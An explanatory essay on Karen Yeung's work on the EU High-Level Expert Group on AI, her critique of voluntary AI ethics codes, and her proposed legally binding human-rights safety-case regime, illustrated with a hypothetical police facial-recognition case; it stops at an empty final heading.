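# Karen Yeung on the EU High-Level Expert Group and ethics-based AI governance

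## The EU expert group, its ethics guidelines and Yeung's place in it, 2018–2020

Karen Yeung is a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, where she has worked in both the law school and the school of computer science since 2018. From June 2018 to June 2020 she was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a group of 52 people that the European Commission convened to advise it on AI. The group's best-known work is the voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019. During the same years, Yeung argued in print that voluntary codes cannot protect people from harm by AI systems, and that developers should have duties that a public authority can enforce.

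### Why the Commission chose voluntary guidelines

The fullest account of the Commission's reasons comes from two insiders, Yeung and Nathalie Smuha, a KU Leuven lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission. Their chapter, *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha 2025), describes a Commission under two pressures in 2018. The United States and China were far ahead in the "AI race". In Europe, public anger at technology companies had grown since 2015 and intensified after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a firm allegedly used personal data to manipulate voters. The Commission responded by turning its political ideals into a brand, AI with "European values", which it placed between Chinese state direction and American laissez-faire.

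New legislation did not suit that plan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, took effect only in 2018. Officials believed it would guard against the risks of AI, and they could hardly call it out of date so soon. Industry was warning that regulation would stifle innovation and leave Europe further behind. Technology firms were also publishing their own ethics codes, an example of self-regulation, in which firms or a whole industry write and police their own rules. Unlike those codes, the Guidelines were written by an independent group at a public body's request, but each firm still decides whether to adopt them and then checks its own compliance.

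Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, adds a more practical motive. The Commission wanted a single framework for the EU market because national governments, international bodies and private initiatives had produced so many lists of principles that a company trading across the EU could not tell which to follow. The Commission also asked the group to write Policy and Investment Recommendations for EU institutions and member states, including advice on whether the law needed to change. Critics of the Guidelines tended to overlook this second task.

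### Who sat on the group

The Commission chose the members through an open call, looking for a balance of gender, age and geographic origin as well as expertise. The 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. Counts of industry members differ. The 2025 chapter puts industry's share at about 50%, with academia and civil society together making up the rest. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, an article published in English by the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, counts 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobbying associations. It compares these with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

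The two published figures agree once the associations are counted, as the lower figure of 23 covers only companies. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, goes further in its post *Laying down the law on AI*, describing a business majority. Business members made up half of the 52, which is not a majority, though some members are hard to classify. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, is listed under AI Finland and two companies, Huhtamaki and Sanoma. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, counted him as a third voice for the software company SAP because he sat on its supervisory board. She also pointed out that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

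The voting rule matters more than the exact share. Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted texts by consensus and would vote only if consensus failed. Smuha presents this as a safeguard, since no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. It also meant a determined minority could hold up any sentence, and a bloc of half the group certainly could. The members also had little time, with six months from their first meeting to produce a public draft and nine to finish the text.

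### From fundamental rights to a checklist

The Guidelines start from fundamental rights, the basic entitlements of every person that EU law protects, usually called "human rights" outside the EU. Their goal is "Trustworthy AI", which should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robust means that the AI does not cause harm by accident, even when intentions are good.

The group derived four principles from the rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people can find out how a system works and who answers for it. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which went out for consultation on 18 December 2018, gives an example of the reasoning. The right to human dignity recognises that every person has inherent worth, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which gives the principle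 of autonomy. To honour that principle, a developer needs people's informed consent. The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence or "do good", which the members argued over and then dropped.

The principles in turn yield seven requirements for an AI system, cut down from ten in the draft:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
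5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

A final chapter turns each requirement into questions that a firm puts to itself, known as the assessment list.

Under the requirement of human agency and oversight, for example, a company that wants to build software to rank job applicants should first assess whether and how the system could affect fundamental rights. The software should help people make informed decisions and should not manipulate them. In the December draft, the questions on oversight included whether a human can take control at each stage, whether there is a "stop button", and who in the organisation verifies that the system stays under human responsibility. The company's own staff answer these questions, and they need not show the answers to anyone. The company can also skip the whole exercise, since, as Klöver and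 Fanta note, a breach has no legal consequences. Data protection and discrimination law still bind the company, as they did before the Guidelines existed.

Many members doubted that the assessment list was ready. The original plan was to try it on a few use cases first, but the timetable did not allow this, so the group proposed a pilot instead. Organisations tested the list from June to December 2019, and the final version came out in July 2020 as a web tool. The pilot changed the questions, but the European Commission describes the tool as a self-assessment checklist, so firms still assess themselves.

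The group gave almost no guidance on lawfulness, the first of the three components. Its December draft had combined respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles in one component called "ethical purpose". The draft received more than 500 comments, and many commenters objected that it confused ethics with law. At worst, they said, it pointed towards ethics washing, which means professing ethical principles to look responsible or put off regulation, without accepting real constraints. The group set up a small "legal task force" to go through the text and remove that risk. It separated "lawful" from "ethical" and repeated that the Guidelines were no substitute for legislation.

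The Guidelines did not explain what the law required. They discussed fairness at length, for example, but did not tell developers which discrimination statute covered their product. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues (2021) wrote in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the Guidelines had addressed only ethical and robust AI, not lawful AI. Access Now had made the same complaint in the week the Guidelines were published, and had asked the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI and the gaps in them.

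### The dispute over red lines

The group's sharpest disagreement was over which uses of AI Europe should rule out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining these "red lines". Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that they held several workshops and settled on examples such as research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to have the term erased from the entire document, and both "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were removed. Pachl blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the two journalists.

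Neither expression appears in the draft of December 2018, so if Metzinger's account is right, the argument over the words was lost before any version was made public. The draft still covered the four topics, under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", but in softer terms. It asked for a transparent procedure for citizen scoring and, ideally, a chance to opt out. It warned that autonomous weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race and supported the European Parliament's call for a common binding position, but also said that such weapons can reduce collateral damage. The members stated that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raised concerns.

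Between December and April, a passage on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness or a general AI that improves itself without supervision, shrank to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Industry was not the main force behind this change. Smuha reports that the members debated the passage until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are general AI and the beneficence principle, not the red lines.

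Metzinger overstated the case when he said that the April text no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. After the consultation the group added a section on trade-offs, which states that certain rights, including human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against anything else. It also states that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development or use of the system "should not proceed in that form". But this leaves the judgement to the organisation that wants to use the system. The April text has no flat rule against citizen scoring. Such a rule would have let any outsider point to a breach without weighing trade-offs.

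### Ethics washing: the charge and the defence

In an op-ed in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time" (quoted in Haggstrom 2019). He argued that the longer the debate lasts, the longer a company's business model escapes the law, and he thought politicians did the same when they set up commissions in place of rules. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final text, shared his disappointment. In extracts published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also attacked the central concept, writing that only humans can be trustworthy and that "trustworthy AI" is therefore a story for developing future markets. Yet in the same piece he called the Guidelines both a compromise "of which I am not proud" and the best text in the world on the subject, with nothing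 comparable in the United States or China.

There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready in time, and that this work was still on hold the following April. But the Commission had set the deadline, and an overloaded committee would explain the pause as well as a stalling tactic would, so it is easier to show that industry gained time than that it planned to.

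Bonefeld-Dahl gave the industry's view on the day of publication. In a statement in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the guidelines a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced them. She had been co-rapporteur for the assessment list, and she put most emphasis on the pilot and did not mention red lines. She said policy-makers could avoid unforeseen consequences by first trying the list in real organisations.

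Hidvegi and her co-author Daniel Leufer defended the Guidelines on different grounds. They wanted binding law, and thought principles built on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would be easier to turn into regulation later. Smuha thought the complaint about voluntariness was misdirected. She argued that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, an expert group has no power to make law, many EU regulations already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. This is a fair defence of the members, but a weaker one of the Commission, which had written the mandate.

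### The Recommendations of June 2019

The group's second text somewhat weakens the charge of ethics washing, at least against the group as a whole. On 26 June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, the group published 33 Policy and Investment Recommendations. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had opposed each other over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting them. Many of the recommendations concern money, skills and data sharing, as a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2019) shows, but the group also asked for new legal safeguards. It wanted regulation in proportion to risk, including risks to society as well as to individuals, and a precautionary approach where AI creates "unacceptable" risks or threatens substantial harm. It also wanted adherence to the Guidelines to be mandatory for AI in the public sector.

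The wording for private firms was more cautious. The group asked the Commission to *consider* requiring that systems with a significant impact on people's lives undergo an assessment that covers fundamental rights, be traceable and auditable, and be subject to oversight before use. It also wanted effective redress for those harmed. In their chapter, Smuha and Yeung interpret the Recommendations as a sign that the group thought non-binding ethics insufficient. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation on AI, though Smuha and Yeung leave open whether the group had prompted her.

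The Recommendations restored one of the lost red lines. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reports that the group now recommended a ban on Chinese-style citizen scores, along with limits on mass surveillance. The article criticizes much of the rest for calling only for further study, and reports that Metzinger and Hidvegi publicly condemned the result. Access Now judged that the Recommendations took steps in the right direction but fell short on enforcement.

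In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, found significant deficits in how the group framed the problem and in the representation and expertise behind its proposals. He also faulted the group for failing to acknowledge the power and infrastructure on which the information economy rests. If a few companies control the data and the computing systems, a duty to assess each AI product separately does not change that. MIT Technology Review later reported his description of the group's work as lacklustre, and the view that industry had "heavily captured" it. The Recommendations were only advice, but Veale's criticism, unlike Metzinger's complaint about voluntary ethics, would still apply if the Commission turned them into binding law.

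### Yeung's documented part

There is little record of Yeung's own role in the group. The December draft lists her as a member, under Birmingham University. In *Standard Declaration of Interests (DoI) Form*, a disclosure for later advisory work, Yeung (2023) dates her membership from June 2018 to June 2020 and describes it as participation as an expert in a group convened to draft ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. She mentions no drafting subgroup or rapporteur's post. From March 2018 to September 2019, she was also rapporteur for a committee on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

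Smuha states that every member signed the Guidelines and that none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion, so Yeung must have signed without one. Her signature is weak evidence of what she thought, because the first page says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the text. As a lawyer she would have been an obvious choice for the legal task force, but Smuha does not name its members. Klöver and Fanta do not mention Yeung in their account of the red lines. In his, Metzinger names one ally, Bergmann, and describes a bloc of industry opponents, but gives no basis for placing her on either side.

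## Yeung's case against voluntary ethics codes, 2019

In June 2019, two months after the expert group published the Guidelines, Yeung circulated a book chapter she had written with Andrew Howes, a computer scientist, and Ganna Pogrebna, a behavioural economist. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019), they called voluntary AI ethics a failure and argued that the industry's codes amounted to "little more than a marketing exercise". Oxford University Press published the final version in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in July 2020 (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2020).

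Yeung and her co-authors were mainly worried about harm to people's rights. Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters threatened free elections. Software that informs custody decisions can threaten the right to a fair trial, and automated decisions about housing, credit or benefits can discriminate. They cited her 2019 study for the Council of Europe, on AI and responsibility for human rights, to support the point that these systems work at a new speed and scale, so one system can affect millions of people.

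### Why the authors think the codes fail

Yeung and her co-authors start from the claim that "AI ethics" has no agreed content. They call it an "empty vessel" that anyone, including the largest technology firms, can fill with the ethics they prefer. They accept that words such as "transparency" and "fairness" appear in many codes, and that reasonable people disagree about hard cases, but they find no agreed minimum below which conduct is plainly unethical. For example, two firms can both promise fairness in hiring software when one means equal error rates for men and women and the other means applying the same formula to everyone. They do not compare the codes systematically, but the Commission had also worried about competing lists of principles.

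The codes also lack an account of the society they are supposed to serve. Human rights in a liberal democracy belong to a wider idea of political life, in which people are free to pursue their own version of a good life under the rule of law. Most codes, the authors write, contain principles "effectively plucked out of the air". Nothing in such a list explains why it includes privacy but not freedom of association. This part of the argument is the most abstract and the least well supported. Its only example is the Beijing AI Principles, which came from a research academy, not a company.

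A more practical problem is that principles conflict. A firm that wants to test its hiring software for racial bias may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which its privacy principle discourages it from collecting. Yeung and her co-authors argue that codes generally fail to acknowledge such conflicts, and that the few that acknowledge them offer little beyond advice to ask an ethics expert. The firm can then settle the conflict as it likes, or ignore it.

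The codes also lack enforcement, since no outside body checks whether a firm has complied, punishes it if it has not, or compensates the people harmed. The authors quote Thilo Hagendorff, who had evaluated a range of AI ethics guidelines and concluded that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". A firm that breaks its code may lose some of its reputation, but Hagendorff considered this a weak threat.

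Finally, competition rewards firms that break their codes. The first company to enter a digital market can often keep it, because a service such as Google Maps becomes more useful as more people use it. A company that delays a product to study its effects on rights may therefore lose the market to a rival that skips the study. The authors cite Neil Gunningham, an expert on regulation, who found that pure self-regulation rarely achieves social objectives because private and public interests diverge. They say there is "overwhelming evidence" that the technology industry does not honour its voluntary commitments. The only source they give is a UK parliamentary report on Facebook, which is thin support for a claim about a whole industry.

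None of these five premises depends on companies acting in bad faith. A sincere company would face the same rivals and have the same vague principles to work with. The accusation of ethics washing goes further because it concerns motive, and for this the authors rely on other writers. They take the term from Ben Wagner, who made the charge in the title of his 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the Commission's justice department, called the ethics initiatives a "genius move" by an industry that wanted to delay work on the law. Hagendorff also thought the guidelines served to persuade legislators that specific laws were unnecessary.

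These are judgements about intention, like Metzinger's charge that industry was buying time, and the chapter offers no internal documents or testimony to prove them. It also records some evidence against them. Microsoft had asked governments to regulate facial recognition, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had accepted the need for some regulation of social media. Hagendorff answered that such requests remain vague. The five premises would justify binding law even if every company meant well.

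### How far the criticism applies to the Guidelines

The chapter mainly criticises industry codes. The authors say that most governments, "including the EU", have acquiesced in self-regulation, but they discuss the Guidelines only in two footnotes. In one, they credit the Guidelines with putting human rights at their foundation and offering firms an assessment list, but object that they are entirely voluntary and provide for no independent oversight or enforcement. In the other, they note that developers are meant to reason about trade-offs between conflicting principles and document them, but that the Guidelines give "no substantive guidance" on how to do so.

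The first two premises therefore hardly apply to the Guidelines, which take their principles from the EU Charter and the political order behind it. The other three apply, although the footnote on trade-offs is a little harsh, given the Guidelines' rule against trading away human dignity.

The charge that the EU had acquiesced is more doubtful, because companies already had to obey the GDPR, which Yeung later called "a wonderful example" of Europe's belief in legally enforceable standards. The authors last checked their web references on 19 June 2019, a week before the expert group published its Recommendations and asked for new legal safeguards. The Commission had not yet proposed a law specific to AI, so the charge was fair in that respect.

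Yeung spoke more bluntly about the group after leaving it. In the Goethe-Institut interview *Let's Decide on Our Own European Standards and Stick to Them*, she said that its guidelines were based on "very noble and aspirational principles" but that the group "has no power to enforce them". She complained of too many "motherhood and apple pie" statements, meaning values that nobody could disagree with. She wanted a detailed account of the duties that developers and users of AI systems owe to the people they affect. She called the belief that regulation stifles innovation "complete nonsense", pointing out that without law there would be no enforceable contracts or property rights.

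In the same interview she called a Commission proposal for regulating AI "pretty disappointing" because it claimed to be risk-based and, in her view, was not. She probably meant the White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document, rather than the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The interview is undated, but she describes a report called *Automating Society 2020* as recent and says that the expert group began work "over two years ago". The group first met in June 2018, nearly three years before the Commission proposed the Act, so the interview probably dates from the second half of 2020 or shortly afterwards.

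### Why human rights instead

Yeung and colleagues propose international human rights as the standard for ethical AI, for reasons that largely correspond to their complaints about the codes. Human rights are widely shared norms, set out in the Universal Declaration of 1948 and in regional treaties, and rest on the equal dignity of every person. They are also part of the constitution of democratic states, so they come with an account of the political community they protect. Courts have a tested method for resolving conflicts between rights and have produced a large body of rulings. In many countries, a person whose rights have been violated can take the matter to an institution with the power to act.

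The authors illustrate the method with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which 47 countries had ratified at the time. The article's first paragraph gives everyone the right to freedom of expression. The second allows restrictions only if they are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as public safety, the prevention of crime, or the protection of the rights of others. The authors note that a state could restrict expression to protect privacy or free elections, provided it goes no further than needed.

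Suppose a government orders social media platforms to remove automated accounts that spread false polling dates. The order restricts expression, so the government has to justify it. A court would ask whether a law authorises the order, whether it serves a listed purpose (here, protecting other people's right to vote), and whether it is necessary and proportionate. An order limited to false polling dates might well pass. An order to remove all criticism of election officials would fail, because a narrower measure would protect voters just as well. A code that only lists "free expression" and "democracy" as principles provides no such test for telling the two orders apart.

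The example also exposes two difficulties. The first is that Article 10 protects people against interference "by public authority", so it does not directly stop a private platform from removing posts under its own rules. Making human rights binding on AI companies in the way the authors want would require new legislation, which they propose. The second is that a court examines one dispute after the event, with arguments from both sides, while a developer has to decide in advance how software will treat millions of people. The authors believe that past rulings can guide developers. But they also expect freedom of expression, the right they chose to illustrate the legal method, to be "fiendishly difficult" to build into software, and think privacy, non-discrimination and some rights to due process will be easier.

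### Objections to the argument

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, has warned that criticism of ethics washing can turn into "ethics bashing", which reduces ethics to corporate codes and ethics boards. Critics who dismiss moral reasoning because companies misuse it have no way to judge whether a law is good. The warning is sound, but Yeung and her co-authors mostly avoid the mistake. They describe human rights as moral entitlements that people have whether or not the law recognises them, and they want engineers to use design methods that applied ethicists developed. They object to letting companies choose the ethical standards and judge their own compliance.

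Other critics consider human rights too Western or too individualistic to govern AI. Smuha has surveyed and rejected these objections. The chapter has an answer to the objection that they are too Western, since the Universal Declaration is a global text and the Americas and Africa have their own human rights treaties. But the authors weaken that answer by also recommending human rights as part of liberal democracy. That is a good reason for the EU to adopt them, but not for a government that rejects liberal democracy. The authors acknowledge that states differ considerably in how enforceable they make these rights.

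The objection about individualism is harder to answer. Human rights courts mostly hear complaints from individuals about specific violations. When a company uses AI to steer what millions of voters read, the effect on each voter may be too small to prove, even if the election as a whole suffers badly. Yeung and her co-authors partly answer this objection by linking human rights to democracy and the rule of law, and by asking for checks before a system is used, which do not depend on a victim coming forward. They also concede that human rights do not cover every value that AI may harm.

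There is also evidence that self-regulation can work. The authors themselves cite the US nuclear industry, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They attribute its success to the industry being a "community of shared fate". A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each operator had a reason to make sure the others were safe. But a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also stood behind the scheme, so its success is weak evidence that self-regulation works without law.

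One AI company's failures can hurt the others to some extent, since many of their codes were a response to public anger at the whole industry. But a reactor accident is hard to hide, while someone rejected for a job by biased software may never find out. In her interview, Yeung also compared the technology industry with genetics. When a researcher in China edited the genome of human embryos, other scientists condemned him because their field already had shared norms about what was acceptable. She saw no such restraint in the technology industry, where the culture was to "move fast and break things".

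### Whether companies keep their commitments

Researchers have since produced much better evidence on voluntary commitments than the authors had in 2019. Most of it concerns promises about the safety of advanced AI models, not the older codes on fairness and privacy, so it is relevant mainly to the claims about enforcement and competition.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest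 at 13%.

These figures are not rates of compliance. A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found too little public evidence, even if it had kept its promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some scores are also too high. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

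All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Eleven showed nothing on the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and the average score for that commitment was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores reported there cannot average that high.) This pattern is roughly what Yeung and her co-authors would have predicted, although companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Peer pressure may have helped, as it did in the nuclear industry, but all six members were also among the first to sign and may have been more committed from the start.

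At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies made a promise that is easier to check. They agreed to publish a framework explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

A company can also publish a framework without committing to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the study rates what companies promise, not what they do. Yet a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have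 scored 54%, so most could have promised far more. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, so it is hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its word. Several measure risk relative to competitors' practices, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaching its own framework.

Some of the largest companies have since loosened their promises. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some now made a pause depend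 on what competitors did. This is close to what we would expect from the argument about competition. A company that rewrites a pledge has not strictly broken it, but a pledge gives no protection if the company can rewrite it once the burden of keeping it becomes clear.

The grades deserve some caution because the institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The finding about pauses is less open to these doubts, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published pledge.

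California has begun to enforce companies' own promises by law. Stelling and colleagues report that its statute SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of its models. The allegation remains unproven. Under a purely voluntary code, OpenAI would face no fine even if the allegation were true.

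## The legally binding regime proposed in their place, 2019–2020

In the second half of their chapter, Yeung and colleagues propose replacing voluntary codes with a legal regime they call "human rights-centred design, deliberation and oversight". Anyone who develops, owns or operates an AI system would have a legal duty to show a public authority that the system complies with human rights, and riskier systems would face closer scrutiny. This is a form of meta-regulation, in which the law sets the goal and firms choose how to reach it, then prove to a regulator that they have. The authors offer the regime as a sketch that needs long research, not as a draft statute.

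### The four principles

The principle of *design and deliberation* applies before a system exists. Developers must design the system to comply with human rights. If they find that it poses a high risk to those rights, they must also consult the people it will affect, who have no veto, and redesign the system or the business model behind it until the remaining risk is tolerable.

*Assessment, testing and evaluation* covers the system from the first proposal to everyday use, including its training data. A developer who finds a serious risk must modify the system. If the threat to rights remains disproportionate, the developer must abandon the system in that form. After launch, the provider files regular test results with the authority and records adverse incidents, including complaints from the public. After each incident, the provider must reassess the system and publicly register any changes.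 The authors want this "AI vigilance" because systems in real use behave in ways that developers can hardly foresee, and the effects can spread fast.

*Independent oversight, investigation and sanction* requires the state to give a regulator the money, technical skill and legal powers to enforce the other duties. For the most sensitive systems, the law could also require a licence before use.

Under *traceability, evidence and proof*, developers must document their main design decisions and tests, and build the system to log its own operation, like an aircraft's black box. Outsiders need not understand everything a system does, but an auditor must have enough evidence to hold people accountable for it. A developer without such records would be in breach even if the system had harmed nobody.

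The authors want a regulator that can impose sanctions, but do not specify which sanctions. They criticise voluntary codes for offering victims no redress, yet none of their own four principles provides compensation. Someone wrongly refused a benefit because of faulty software could report it and trigger a review, but would need some other law to recover the money.

### The safety case

The authors borrow their main tool from industries such as offshore oil. In a safety case, an operator sets out a documented argument, with evidence, that it has its hazards under control. Britain adopted the method offshore in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster. The chapter relies on an account by Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, who was explaining the method to American regulators after the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Hopkins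 (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, lists five features and argues that a working regime needs them all:

1. The operator identifies every major hazard, the controls for it, and the measures that keep those controls working.
2. The operator makes its case to the regulator, which accepts or rejects it.
3. The regulator is competent, independent and well funded.
4. Workers help to prepare the case, and inspectors consult them on site.
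5. The operator has a general duty of care to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

In the AI version, the people a system affects take the place of the workforce. They are in a weaker position than rig workers, who know the equipment and can elect representatives. People who walk past a camera may not know that software is checking their faces.

The general duty of care is meant to prevent box-ticking. Without it, an operator could complete the required hazard analysis, miss an obvious danger and still claim to have complied. Hopkins illustrates the problem with BP's refinery at Texas City, where a US regulator proposed $87 million in new fines in 2009, partly because existing relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most refineries did not meet it either. Under a general duty, a court would ask whether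 BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, even if the standard was not binding.

A company would breach a similar duty for AI if it filled in a human rights assessment but overlooked plain evidence of racial bias. Yeung and colleagues add that a developer could not fulfil this duty by hiring a lawyer to certify the system.

### From "reasonably practicable" to proportionate

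According to Hopkins, courts generally take "as low as reasonably practicable" to mean that an operator must adopt an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a footnote, Yeung and colleagues propose the test of necessity and proportionality as the human rights equivalent.

The change alters what the operator must justify. An oil company deciding whether to fit another automatic cutout compares the cost with the reduction in risk, and usually takes the drilling itself for granted. Under the human rights test, the operator must show that the interference with a right serves a legitimate aim, that no milder measure would achieve it, and that the benefit justifies the remaining interference. Article 10 of the European Convention does not include a developer's wish to save money among the aims that can justify restricting free expression. The test may also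 rule out using the system at all.

Offshore regulators often judge what is practicable by good industry practice. Hopkins reports that the British regulator came to rely on this approach after moving away from cost-benefit calculations, which require a price on human life. For AI, the approach would bring back much of what the authors object to in self-regulation, because an error rate that every supplier tolerates would become the standard. An AI regulator would have to rely on human rights rulings instead, and few of those concerned AI in 2019.

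### An example: live facial recognition

The authors name one candidate for licensing before use, facial recognition that governments use to identify people in public places, but they do not work through it. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a police force wants to put cameras on a shopping street to find people wanted for violent crimes. The cameras scan 50,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. The software detects 80% of the wanted people and gives a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else.

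| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Not wanted (49,990) | about 50 | about 49,940 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.9%, since the software was wrong about only 52 people in 50,000. But only 8 of its roughly 58 alerts were correct, so about six in seven identified the wrong person. Software that never gave an alert would have found nobody, yet its accuracy would have been higher, at 99.98%.

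**Design and deliberation.** Before ordering the cameras, the force would have to consult people who use the street, including groups the software might misidentify more often. Those consulted might ask the force to limit the watchlist to serious offences, delete the faces of everyone who does not match, and keep the cameras away from protests. These requests concern privacy and freedom of assembly. Even perfectly accurate software could threaten those rights, because it would still scan 49,990 people the police had no reason to look for.

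**Assessment, testing and evaluation.** The supplier and the force would need to show who receives the false alerts. If 10,000 of the passers-by belonged to an ethnic minority and received 30 of the 50 false alerts, their risk of a false alert would be six times that of everyone else, with the same overall accuracy. The supplier and the force would also need to show what happens after an alert, because a search or an arrest is a much greater interference than a glance from an officer who sees the mistake.

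The force then has to prove a benefit. *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (Yeung and Li, 2025) examines police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. It distinguishes functional performance, such as how often the software matches a face correctly, from operational effectiveness, or whether the software helps the police achieve something useful, and argues that testers must set the criteria for success in advance. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* summarises Yeung and Li's finding that the trials failed to demonstrate clear benefits. In the invented case, the force would have to explain how many of the eight people its officers would have found anyway, for example by visiting their homes.

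More recent police figures are better on this point but leave the same question open. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are a real result, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed.

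**Independent oversight, investigation and sanction.** The force would submit its argument and evidence to the regulator, which could refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as a cap on false alerts. Inspectors would later check that the controls work, for instance that officers compare the two faces before they stop anyone.

This would reverse the burden of proof in a court challenge. When the High Court considered the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in 2026, the judges said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds", according to The Record. Yet the National Physical Laboratory had found that facial recognition technology used by police was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups in its search results. A court can leave such a question aside if the claimant does not argue it properly, but the proposed regime would require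 the force to answer it before using the technology.

The British government's plans of November 2026 would provide part of such a regime. The Home Office announced independent testing for bias, a legal requirement that police use be proportionate, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases. But the injunction would come after a force had broken the rules, whereas licensing would require approval before first use.

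**Traceability, evidence and proof.** The system would log each alert, the software version, the watchlist and the officer's decision. Without this record, nobody could check the false alert rate or reconstruct a wrongful stop. But logging every face would also seriously intrude on privacy, so the force would have to justify what it stores as well as what it scans.

### Whether safety cases work

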